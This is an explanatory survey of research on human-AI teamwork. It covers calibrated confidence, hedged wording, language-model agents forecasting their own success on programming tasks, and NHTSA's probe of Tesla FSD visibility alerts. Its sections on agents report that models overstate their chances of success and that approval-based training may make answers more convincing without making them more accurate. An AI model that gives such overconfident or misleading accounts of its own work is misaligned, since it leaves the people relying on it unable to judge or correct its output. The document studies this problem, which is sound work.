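In one experiment, 1,626 people judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%, but people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time. People with the AI's help also did better than either people or the AI alone on the other two tasks. However, everyone who had the AI's help saw both its recommendation and its confidence, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the gain.

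Some participants also saw an explanation, such as highlighting on the words that most influenced the AI. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over the confidence score alone. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Bansal and colleagues tried to prevent this with an adaptive version that also argued for the second most likely answer when the AI was unsure. People then agreed less often with recommendations the AI was unsure about, but this did not significantly improve their accuracy, which also depends on finding the right answer after rejecting a wrong one.

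The results for individual questions support Zhang's explanation. The beer reviews and law school questions included many items that people found hard and the AI got right. The book reviews had few of these, and the AI's help raised accuracy by only 2% over people working alone, compared with 20% on the law school questions. The tasks also differed in other ways, so this evidence is not conclusive.

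### When the person knows more than the machine

A person with information that the machine lacks can correct some of its errors. But Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that this information can also keep her from making the best use of a calibrated report. Their proof assumes that a rational person does not become less willing to act when either her own confidence or the AI's rises.

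An invented example with 200 patients shows how this can mislead a doctor. For each patient, she first forms a suspicion, strong or weak, that the patient has a disease, and then sees the AI's estimate.

| Patients who are ill | AI reports 20% | AI reports 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's suspicion is weak | 8 of 80 (10%) | 52 of 80 (65%) |
| Doctor's suspicion is strong | 12 of 20 (60%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
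| All | 20 of 100 (20%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |

The bottom row shows that the AI's report is calibrated. If treating a healthy patient is as bad as missing an ill one, the doctor should treat anyone who is more likely than not to be ill. When her suspicion is strong, she should therefore treat the patient if the AI reports 20% but not if it reports 60%. This could happen if a harmless condition that resembles the disease raises both her suspicion and the AI's estimate. The rule gives the right decision for 148 of the 200 patients, but a sensible doctor is unlikely to discover it. The best rule that never counts a higher AI estimate as a reason to withhold treatment gets 144 right. The AI alone would get 140, and the doctor alone 120.

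Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's remedy is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the person's own confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. In this example, the AI would report 10% or 65% to a doctor whose suspicion was weak and 60% or 40% to one whose suspicion was strong, and the doctor could treat every patient above 50%. They prove that this method ensures alignment, meaning that the event is never less likely when both the person's and the AI's confidence are higher. If alignment is only approximate, the loss from following a sensible rule is at most proportional to the misalignment.

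The method requires the person to state her confidence before she sees the AI's, and engineers need a record of results for each level she might state. A radiologist may have time to state her confidence first, but a driver with seven seconds to take over doesn't.

Alignment also reduces how much a person has to learn. If she has four levels of confidence and the AI has ten, there are 40 combinations, and without alignment she may have to learn the best response to each one separately. According to *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, with perfect alignment she needs only one cut-off for each of her own four levels. The proof assumes that she finds out what the right decision was every time.

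The practical gain from realignment has been small so far. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, players of a card game saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the whole pile. Three groups had the same calibrated AI, but the researchers varied its alignment with the players by biasing which cards they saw. Among players whose first guess was poor, those in the better-aligned groups ended with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the worst-aligned group. A fourth group saw the same biased cards as the worst-aligned group, but with the AI's confidence recalibrated to suit them, and gained about two points. The two-point gain better indicates what an engineer could achieve, because an engineer can change the AI's report but usually not what the person knows. More calibration data might increase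 the gain.

### No rule is safe for every team

A team that follows whichever partner is more confident can do worse than either partner alone, even if both give calibrated confidence, as another invented example shows.

| Machine's confidence | Person's confidence | Cases | Machine right | Person right | More confident partner right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 50 | 45 | 50 | 45 |
| 60% | 80% | 20 | 20 | 6 | 6 |
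| 60% | 50% | 30 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| All | | 100 | 75 | 71 | 61 |

Both partners are calibrated. The machine is right in 45 of the 50 cases it marks 90% and 30 of the 50 it marks 60%. The person is right in 56 of the 70 cases she marks 80% and 15 of the 30 she marks 50%. The rule of following the more confident partner fails because she is wrong in 14 of the 20 cases where she is more confident than the machine. Of her 56 correct answers at 80%, 50 are in cases where the rule follows the machine.

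This pattern is contrived, but no fixed rule can avoid the danger altogether. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, cite a "no free lunch" theorem by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg. It states that no fixed, non-trivial rule for combining two or more calibrated predictions can guarantee results at least as good as those of the worse predictor. (Always following the same partner is a trivial rule.)

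The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every team, but a particular team can still do well if it knows how its members' errors overlap. A team that had kept the records in the table could follow the person in the first and third rows and the machine in the second, and get 85 cases right. It could not work out which partner to follow in each row from separate calibration data for each partner.

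### Advice, combination or delegation

In most of these experiments the machine advises and the person decides. Nalisnick and colleagues compare this arrangement with two others. In one, called combination, software merges the person's answer with the machine's probabilities. In the other, called delegation, software assigns each case to the person or the machine.

When software combines a person's answer with the machine's prediction, she doesn't have to weigh the machine's confidence against her own, but the combination loses some of what she knows. If she answers only "malignant" or "benign", the software receives the same answer whether she is sure or guessing. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the combined prediction therefore doesn't preserve the person's calibration, even when it preserves the machine's.

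One common way to combine the two uses Bayes' rule and assumes that, once the true answer is fixed, the person's answer is independent of the machine's prediction. Suppose an AI gives a mole an 80% chance of being malignant. A doctor also calls it malignant, as she does for 75% of malignant moles and 25% of benign ones. The formula gives

(0.75 × 0.8) / (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2) = 92%

But if she looked at the same photograph and noticed the same things as the AI, her answer adds no evidence. The chance is still 80%, and the formula gives a different figure because it counts the same evidence twice.

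Better calibration of the machine doesn't always improve the combined results of person and machine. When Nalisnick and colleagues combined an image classifier with people's labels for the same photographs, the best-calibrated version of the classifier never gave the best combined results. In a test with skin lesions, they simulated a person who saw only the patient's age and sex and the position of the lesion, while the classifier saw only the image. In that test, the best-calibrated classifier did give the best results.

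Delegation has the opposite weakness, working badly when the person has information the software lacks. Suppose that, for a certain kind of image, a machine is right 80% of the time. A doctor is right 95% of the time if she has treated the patient before and 55% if she hasn't, and she has treated half the patients before. Software that sees only the image has only her 75% average to go on, so it always chooses the machine. If she could choose, she would take the patients she knew and leave the rest to the machine, and the team would be right 87.5% of the time.

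Nalisnick and colleagues recommend combination over delegation when the person has a lot of information of her own. Advice also lets her use that information, but only if she can judge when it should outweigh the machine's. The evidence that calibration helps her judge this is mixed. Nalisnick and colleagues cite a study by Cao, Liu and Huang in which confidence scores helped people whether or not the scores were calibrated. The theorems in Nalisnick and colleagues' paper assume that the person is calibrated, but people often aren't, and the paper tests its delegation results only in small simulations.

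### Confidence when partners disagree

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a trivia tournament that tested both delegation and advice with experienced players. Teams drawn from 23 people and 16 AI agents played 24 matches. On some questions, an agent could answer by itself unless its team had muted it beforehand. On others, the players agreed on an answer, saw two agents' suggestions, confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

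Teams did better than either people or AI alone. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting agents, and these eight achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight, although they usually muted an agent later than they should have. When taking advice, players more often rejected a correct suggestion (3.9%) than gave up a correct answer for a wrong one (1.7%). They were most likely to reject a correct suggestion when one agent agreed with their wrong answer, and in that situation they did so 64.5% of the time.

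Players most needed the agents' confidence reports when they disagreed with an agent, but choosing between the two answers by the agent's confidence then worked about as well as chance. A report can look accurate overall because it is right about the cases on which both partners agree, but being right about those cases doesn't affect the team's score. Players seem to have gained mainly from what they and the agents knew, and from learning through experience which agents to trust.

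The organisers had also asked for questions that would exploit the different weaknesses of people and AI, so each had an unusually good chance to make up for the other's weaknesses. The agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have surpassed. A stronger AI might leave its partners less to correct.

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how much it matters that a machine expresses doubt in the right cases. They showed 210 people recorded exchanges in which a person told an AI which puzzle piece to place. Participants who saw only the AI's original messages, and not the board, accepted 78% of its wrong placements and could not tell them from right ones. When the researchers added an exact description of the chosen piece, and an expression of doubt whenever the AI was wrong, participants accepted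 36% of the wrong placements and 74% of the right ones.

The researchers could target the doubt so well because they already knew which placements were wrong. When they instead used the AI's own uncertainty, which separated wrong placements from right ones only slightly better than chance, people deferred to the warnings but did not make better decisions. Participants were judging recordings, and their choices did not affect the puzzle, so the study does not show whether the well-targeted warnings would have helped a team finish it.

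## Can language models tell people what they can and cannot do?

The trivia agents and the puzzle-playing AI were language models, and their confidence did little to help their partners choose which answers to accept. A language model can fluently describe its own abilities when asked, but that description may be as wrong as anything else it writes.

### Three kinds of report

Engineers can read a model's confidence from its token probabilities. A token is a word or part of a word, and the model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token and picking one. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used these probabilities in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, they rescaled the probabilities of the letters A to D so that they added up to one. For trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer,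 asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability of "true".

A user can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. The model generates "80%" like any other text, so the figure may not match the token probabilities behind its answer. The model may instead hedge with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". Hedges matter most in practice because users normally see only the wording of an answer.

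Poelitz and colleagues compared all three in their puzzle task, in which the AI had to pick the piece its partner described. GPT-4.1 picked correctly 53% of the time. The table gives its average confidence and its AUC, a standard measure of discrimination. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

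| Confidence in the chosen piece | Average | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 97% | 0.64 |
| Token probability after temperature scaling | 53% | 0.62 |
| Stated confidence | 55% | 0.65 |

The stated confidence was much better calibrated than the raw token probabilities, but it was no better at separating right choices from wrong ones. Temperature scaling corrected the average confidence but did not improve its ability to separate right from wrong choices.

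The models expressed much less doubt in words. When Poelitz and colleagues replayed the instructions with pictures of the board, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of turns, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. The models' stated uncertainty rose when the instructions became vaguer, but hardly changed when the researchers added similar-looking pieces to the board, even though errors rose from 19% to 50%. The models often moved their confidence to one of the similar pieces instead of spreading it among them.

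Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model's wording may be more confident than its token probabilities. One is that once the model has written an answer, the most likely continuation is text that supports it. The other is training on human approval, in which people compare responses and engineers adjust the model to produce more of the kind those people prefer. People tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, so this training may make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. According to Poelitz and colleagues, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) argues that such training also penalises expressions of doubt. But Poelitz and colleagues also cite work by Tian and colleagues in which models trained this way stated percentages that were better calibrated than their token probabilities. The training may therefore affect a model's wording, stated percentages and token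 probabilities differently.

### Forecasting success on a programming task

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor. Its user needs to know whether it will succeed at the whole task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested agents' forecasts of their own success on 100 programming tasks from the SWE-bench Pro collection, where a typical solution changes 107 lines across four files. All three models they tested now have successors.

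After an agent attempted each task, automated tests checked whether its patch (the set of changes it made) worked. Separate copies of the same model estimated the chance of success. One copy saw only the task and the existing code, another reviewed the finished patch, and a third reviewed the patch and was told to look for bugs. The table gives the average estimates, with AUC in brackets.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
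|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Forecast before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| Forecast from the finished patch | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| Forecast after looking for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

Every average forecast was much too high. The forecasts were also weak at separating successes from failures, and with only 100 tasks, they may have been no better than chance in most cases. The 95% interval for GPT's discrimination score before the work runs from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.75. Seeing the finished patch did not help, and may have made discrimination slightly worse. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. In one case, a reviewer gave an 85% chance of success to a one-line patch that failed. The copy of the model that was looking for bugs noticed that another part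 of the program would still leave out the new information, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

Looking for bugs improved calibration for all three models, but it did not necessarily reveal which patches were bad. GPT's forecasts fell almost as much on successful tasks (11 points) as on failed ones (12 points). A statistical correction fitted to the results calibrated GPT's original forecasts almost perfectly, even though such a correction cannot change which patches rank above others. Gemini's and Claude's forecasts fell more on failed tasks than on successful ones, which would be a real improvement, but the difference was not statistically significant.

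The models' predictions were also unreliable when all three agreed. Before the work began, they made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

### Forecasts during the work

A robot that reassesses itself during a task can warn its partner when conditions change. Kaddour and colleagues tested whether language models could do the same by asking for forecasts a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through each task. Claude's average forecast of success fell from 58% to 37%, then 17%. Its confidence fell by 46 points on tasks it went on to complete and by 38 points on those it failed, so the drop was not a good reason for a user to stop the agent. Only Gemini got better at distinguishing tasks it would complete from those it would fail, with its discrimination score rising from 0.49 to 0.64.

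By contrast, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that all the Claude Sonnet models they tested became more overconfident as they worked. They asked ten OpenAI and Claude models for a new forecast after each tool use on 499 tasks from an earlier collection, SWE-bench Verified. Their experiment and Kaddour's used different tasks, models and prompts, and Kaddour's prompt told the model to look for signs of confusion, which may have encouraged doubt. Only four of Barkan's ten models were significantly better at telling tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail after finishing than after their first step. Models that generated extended reasoning before answering did no better than the others.

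Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models could learn from failure. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, each of which it could accept or decline. A success earned a dollar and a failure lost one. The model had a 50% chance of being able to complete each contract, so accepting them all would earn nothing on average.

By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of those it was offered. Its discrimination had not improved, but its profits rose because it had started using that discrimination to choose contracts. For example, a model that accepts the half of the contracts it rates highest and completes 65% of them earns 0.5 × (0.65 − 0.35), or 15 cents per contract offered. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its acceptance rate and made almost no profit. All the models still gave average forecasts above 50%, so a user who read only Sonnet's forecasts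 would have underestimated how much more cautious it had become.

More capable models were not consistently better at predicting whether they would succeed. On 1,140 short Python tasks, every model Barkan and colleagues tested was overconfident, though most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would not. Newer Claude models seemed to improve on both measures, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) also found that models were generally poor at predicting features of their own answers, such as whether they would find a question difficult, and that larger models were not consistently better.

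Ezra and colleagues point out that a language model cannot run itself to see what it would do. Conlon's robot, by contrast, based its report on simulated runs of the task. An agent could attempt a task several times in a test environment and count its successes, but that would take several times as much computing as doing the task once, and someone would still need a way to recognise success.

### Tools and permissions instead of weather

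A software agent may lack a tool, a permission or experience with a certain kind of task, though fog and darkness do not affect it. Some of these limits are easier to check than the weather. Before work begins, an ordinary program can test whether the agent has access to a database or the internet, and report the result without estimating a probability.

It is harder to work out which tools a task will require. In one task from Kaddour and colleagues, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work began, one copy of the model forecast a 45% chance of success because the agent needed the exact name of a setting and had no outside reference to check. Another copy, after seeing a plausible patch, gave 82%, but the patch failed. The first copy had identified a degraded condition, the missing reference. But the study did not vary the agents' tools or permissions, so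 its results cannot show how reliably models notice such gaps. A better test would give an agent the same task with and without a necessary tool, much as Sakaridis and colleagues photographed the same roads in good and bad weather.

Failures may also be discovered much later. People can see when a delivery robot is stuck, but a faulty patch may seem to work for months until a customer uses the feature it broke. By then, it is too late for the programmer to take over, and she may have accepted many more patches from the same agent. Participants in *Learning to Trust* could correct for overconfidence because they saw the right answer after every trial. A programmer who finds out in June that a patch from January was wrong has far less chance to learn how much to discount the agent's forecasts.

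### What people make of explanations and hedges

Even when a model's token probabilities contain useful information, users may not receive it. Steyvers and colleagues had 301 people estimate the chance that a model's answers were correct. In the first experiment, participants saw the model's usual explanations but not its token probabilities. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, which are all old now.

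| | AUC of token probabilities | AUC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People generally overestimated the models' accuracy and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Participants had less confidence in answers that began "I am not sure" and more confidence in answers with longer explanations, even though the extra length did not help them judge the answers. Their AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was.

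The researchers then estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its token probabilities. They kept only the responses in which the two happened to match, so no participant used a model whose wording always did. People's estimates became better calibrated and their discrimination improved, but their answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most participants knew too little about the subjects to improve on the model. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when participants changed the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

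Using a model can also distort people's judgement of their own ability, and they need that judgement to decide whether to overrule the model. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which a language model raised people's scores on law-school reasoning problems by about three points, but they still overestimated their scores by about four.

Small differences in wording can have a large effect on how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, people relied on answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 84% for "I am sure it's". They also relied 68% of the time on answers that began "I would answer it's", which expresses no particular level of confidence.

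Hedging can improve people's decisions as well as reduce their trust. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 404 people. First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but...", made participants less confident in the system, less likely to agree with it, and more accurate in their own answers. An exploratory analysis suggested that they accepted fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Kim and colleagues report that accuracy increased, although Poelitz and colleagues summarise the experiment as showing no improvement.

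Hedges worked less well in the puzzle study when they were based on the AI's own uncertainty. Of the 42 hedged placements, 29 (69%) were wrong, but about 64% of all placements were wrong, so hedging at random would have done almost as well. Participants accepted correct placements only 49% of the time with a hedge, compared with 87% without one. They were also slightly more likely to accept wrong placements that had no hedge, perhaps because they took the lack of a hedge as a good sign.

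### Judging agents by their record

The players in Gor and colleagues' trivia tournament made little use of the agents' stated confidence. An observer recorded what teams relied on when they revised their answers. It was agreement between the agents in 55% of decisions, the players' own knowledge in 35%, and confidence scores in only 2%. The scores were hard to compare because different people had built the agents, and 90% from one did not mean the same as 90% from another. On one question, an agent gave the wrong chemical element with 93% confidence while its teammate gave the right one with 87%.

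Teams learned more from watching the agents. An agent's recent accuracy best predicted whether its team would mute it. Teams learned slowly this way, since 73% of muting decisions came too late. When the agents disagreed, teams chose the right agent 27% of the time early in the tournament and 75% by the end.

On the questions where agents gave advice, the players' first answers were right 43% of the time, and a randomly chosen agent was right 59% of the time. After discussion, the teams were right 82% of the time. They would have been right 78% of the time if they had always chosen the better of the two agents' answers, which would have required knowing which was right. Players were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer when an agent's explanation cited specific clues from the question.

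### Which earlier findings have researchers retested?

Several findings about other machines also hold for language models. Poelitz's and Kaddour's results confirm that correcting calibration does not by itself improve discrimination. Zhang found that people can judge a machine's answers better without making better decisions. Steyvers and colleagues' results match that finding, though their results come from selected responses rather than a live test. The trivia players and the participants who watched coloured dots both learned from feedback when to trust an AI.

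The findings on live reports have had no comparable test. Kunze's drivers watched a display and had to take over from the car, whereas only researchers saw Kaddour's and Barkan's forecasts. The forecasting experiments measured accuracy, but not whether a programmer would use the forecasts to check the right patches or stop an agent at the right time. They also didn't test whether a few failures after confident forecasts would make the programmer distrust an agent long afterwards, as happened in Dhuliawala's betting game. Warmsley's classifier became a better partner when it had a second network trained to spot its errors. Kaddour and colleagues propose training language models to assess agents in a similar way, but their experiments used only prompts.

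## Do competence reports work outside the laboratory?

Some drivers already receive live competence reports on public roads. An estimated 3.2 million Teslas in the United States have Full Self-Driving (FSD), software that drives the car while the person at the wheel supervises. When fog, glare or dust degrades the cameras' view, FSD should detect this and warn the driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has been investigating since October 2024 whether it does. Its documents contain a lot about how such warnings can fail, but very little about how they affect drivers' trust.

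### A warning system for cameras

NHTSA calls the software behind the warning a degradation detection system. The software assesses whether the cameras' view is still clear enough, and the "FSD Degraded" alert shows the driver this self-assessment as a plain label. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla developed the system in mid-2021, when the company began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone.

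Without radar to check the cameras against, the software has to determine from the camera images alone whether they are good enough. Tesla has not published how it does this. In a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA names two versions, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and asks how large their training datasets were and how often they classified conditions correctly. Both are therefore presumably trained classifiers, which can miss any fault that leaves a plausible image of an empty road.

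Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has defended the removal of radar. According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, he wrote that Tesla's vision software had become so good that radar made the combined signal noisier, and that humans drive with their eyes. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) adds that Musk conceded in private messages that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed at the time. (Electrek is openly critical of Tesla, and its editor disputes that last point.)

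Musk may be right that ordinary radar made FSD worse on most roads, since it returns few points per object. But radar can still help in fog, and it could check the cameras without influencing the steering. The comparison with human eyes also overlooks that a person dazzled by the sun usually knows it and slows down, whereas FSD needs degradation detection to do the same.

### From four crashes to an engineering analysis

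NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla with FSD engaged entered an area of glare, fog or airborne dust. One killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA closed the evaluation and opened an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes. The opening document lists two injury incidents, one injury and one death, so the fatal crash is probably one of those two incidents. NHTSA also planned to examine six more recent incidents that might be related.

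In the crashes that NHTSA had reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more such crashes, and in each one FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA said the data "raise concerns" about both the original and updated versions of the system for detecting camera degradation.

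NHTSA is still investigating and calls the defect "alleged". After its engineering analysis, the regulator can close the case or seek a recall. Such an analysis typically takes up to 18 months, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD in NHTSA visibility crash probe*, so this one could last until about September 2027.

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla the letter, which contains 24 requests due by 12 August. NHTSA later extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). Those eight include the requests about alerts before each crash, the design of the alerts, and an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA believes this document bears on what Tesla understood about the limits of using cameras alone. Electrek infers from the title that the document shows radar detecting things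 that cameras miss, but a title is weak evidence, and the contents are not public.

Neither Tesla's answers nor any outcome appears to be public as of late 2026. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, published after a crash in mid-October, still describes the analysis as ongoing.

Tesla's position is therefore only partly known. Tesla says on its website that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous, which leaves the driver responsible for stepping in. It also said on an earnings call in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting", a new way of processing camera data, eliminates the degradation from glare. NHTSA has asked for a technical description of the method, test results, and an assessment of whether it would have helped in each crash. Better processing could recover detail that earlier software discarded, but not detail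 that the sensor never recorded because the sun had saturated it.

### Three ways the warning can fail

A driver may receive no useful warning for three different reasons, and NHTSA's letter has questions about each.

| Failure | What happens in the car | What NHTSA asked Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| The software does not detect degraded conditions | FSD drives on without an alert | Which conditions the system cannot recognise, and how often its classifiers were right and wrong |
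| It detects them too late | The alert leaves too little time to act | How long each step takes, from the obscurity coming into view to the alert and any disengagement, and how long before each crash the last alert came |
| The driver does not grasp the alert | She misses it, or does not realise that she must act | The colour, size, sound and duration of each alert, whether she can dismiss it, and what studies of drivers informed its design |

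NHTSA has not said how many of the nine crashes belong in each row, and the remedies differ. Detection failures call for a better classifier or another sensor, but even a perfect classifier will not help a driver who doesn't understand the alert.

Timing problems are harder to see in a crash record, because an alert did appear. Suppose a car at 90 km/h is 150 metres, or six seconds, from a stopped lorry when low sun prevents the car's cameras from detecting it. The software waits two seconds to rule out a momentary flash between trees, and the alert appears a second later, with 75 metres left. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², she needs 82 metres to stop, so she hits the lorry at about 36 km/h. If the alert appeared one second earlier, she would stop 18 metres short of the lorry.

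The car could also gain time by slowing down. If it had begun to brake gently, at 3 m/s², as soon as it recognised the glare, the same driver would have stopped about 25 metres short, even with no earlier alert. NHTSA asks what the car does at or before the moment it disengages, including any braking. This matters because a car that simply hands back control in thick fog does so when the driver can see very little herself.

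The two-second wait in the example is meant to prevent false alarms. NHTSA asks Tesla to list every change since April 2023 that reduced false detections of poor visibility and the needless braking they caused, and to describe any trade-offs. Fewer false alarms make the remaining alerts more believable, but with a stricter threshold the system also misses more real fog or detects it later. Judging whether Tesla struck a good balance would require the counts of true and false detections before and after each change.

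### A yellow alert without a chime

Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. NHTSA wants to know why, and whether Tesla studied the effect on drivers' ability to recognise that they need to step in. Electrek presents the change as a softening of the warning. This is a reasonable interpretation, because drivers notice a silent alert only if they look at the screen, and a driver who is supervising properly should be looking at the road. In simulators, drivers also had to keep checking a visual display to benefit from it, and they found this tiring.

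The change may have been reasonable. If the old alert often sounded when FSD went on to drive without trouble, drivers would have learned to ignore it, and a quieter alert might have reserved the chime for real emergencies. This depends on how often the old alert was false and whether a louder alert followed the quieter one when the danger grew, and Tesla hasn't published either.

Sound matters most for drivers who have stopped supervising the car. After a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in California on 13 October 2026, the driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active or linked the crash to poor visibility. If his account is right, he could not have seen a message on a screen.

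NHTSA also asks Tesla to sort the alerts before each crash into visual, visual and audible, and "non-driver facing". An alert in the last category would mean that the software had registered poor visibility but given the driver no competence report. If Tesla's logs contain such alerts, some of the failures were in communication, and Tesla could correct those without improving the cameras or the classifier.

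### What drivers thought the car could do

According to NHTSA, the circumstances of the nine crashes suggest that drivers may have been unaware either that conditions had impaired FSD or that they were responsible for stepping in. A "degraded" alert informs drivers only of the impairment. A driver who thinks the car will cope, or will stop by itself, may read the alert and carry on as before.

Drivers also form expectations before they set off. NHTSA lists 15 public statements, mostly by Tesla and Musk, and asks whether each implies more capability than the system has. In one, Tesla wrote that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post with a video stating that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believes these statements has reason to treat the car's own alert as overcautious.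 NHTSA's documents do not establish that any driver in the nine crashes had read the statements.

One of NHTSA's requests is close to a question about trust calibration. The agency wants Tesla's assessment of how well consumers' expectations of FSD in reduced visibility match its actual capabilities, and any research behind that assessment. This request was not among the eight that received an extension, so Tesla's answer was due on 12 August.

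The investigation will not settle how well FSD warns drivers in all bad conditions, because NHTSA defines reduced visibility as circumstances that the vehicle cannot overcome. It notes that wipers may clear ordinary rain and headlights may overcome darkness. But the object detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested lost the most accuracy at night. A car could therefore detect fog every time and still give no warning on a dark road where it often misses pedestrians.

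### Three crashes out of nine

Tesla began developing an update to degradation detection on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted its report on the fatal crash of 28 November 2023. It later estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. When NHTSA opened the engineering analysis, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

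"Might have affected" is a weaker claim than "would have prevented", because an earlier alert only helps if the driver responds. Tesla's estimate also implies that the update would have made no difference to the other six crashes. Tesla had an interest in the result, since a high figure would suggest that it had fixed the problem and a low one would suggest that degradation detection was not to blame.

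Nine crashes are also too few to estimate how much the update helps in general. Even if they were a random sample of crashes in poor visibility, three out of nine would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 65%. But the sample isn't random, because NHTSA found these crashes in company reports and the media. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all such crashes consistently, which NHTSA thinks may have led to under-reporting.

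### When there is no driver to warn

A car without a steering wheel has to act on its self-assessment. Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi that normally has no wheel or pedals, began carrying paying passengers in Austin in September 2026. UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety* reports that Tesla's guide for emergency crews describes operation in "moderate" rain, fog or snow, which is a vague limit for an operational design domain.

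When conditions exceed such a limit, FSD in a private car can alert the driver and can disengage. The Cybercab would have to slow down, pull over or decline the trip. Without a driver, there is no risk that a distracted one will miss or misread an alert, but there is also no driver who might notice fog that the software has missed. Fog that the software detects late or not at all is therefore at least as serious a problem in the Cybercab as in the private car.

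The public cannot yet check how well Tesla's robotaxis handle this. Reuters reporter David Shepardson wrote that Tesla had claimed confidentiality for all its answers to NHTSA about its robotaxis in Texas, including their safety in poor weather. According to UA.News, Tesla later did the same for its answers about whether the Cybercab meets federal safety standards.

### What data from the road could show

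Crash reports are the main public source on how driver assistance fails, but they are a poor guide to whether warnings work. US carmakers must report crashes in which a driver-assistance system was engaged within 30 seconds of impact. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes reports in which Tesla had blacked out the account of the crash, the software version, and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area. Some reports also arrive late. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA told Tesla that it had identified numerous reports submitted several months or more after the crashes.

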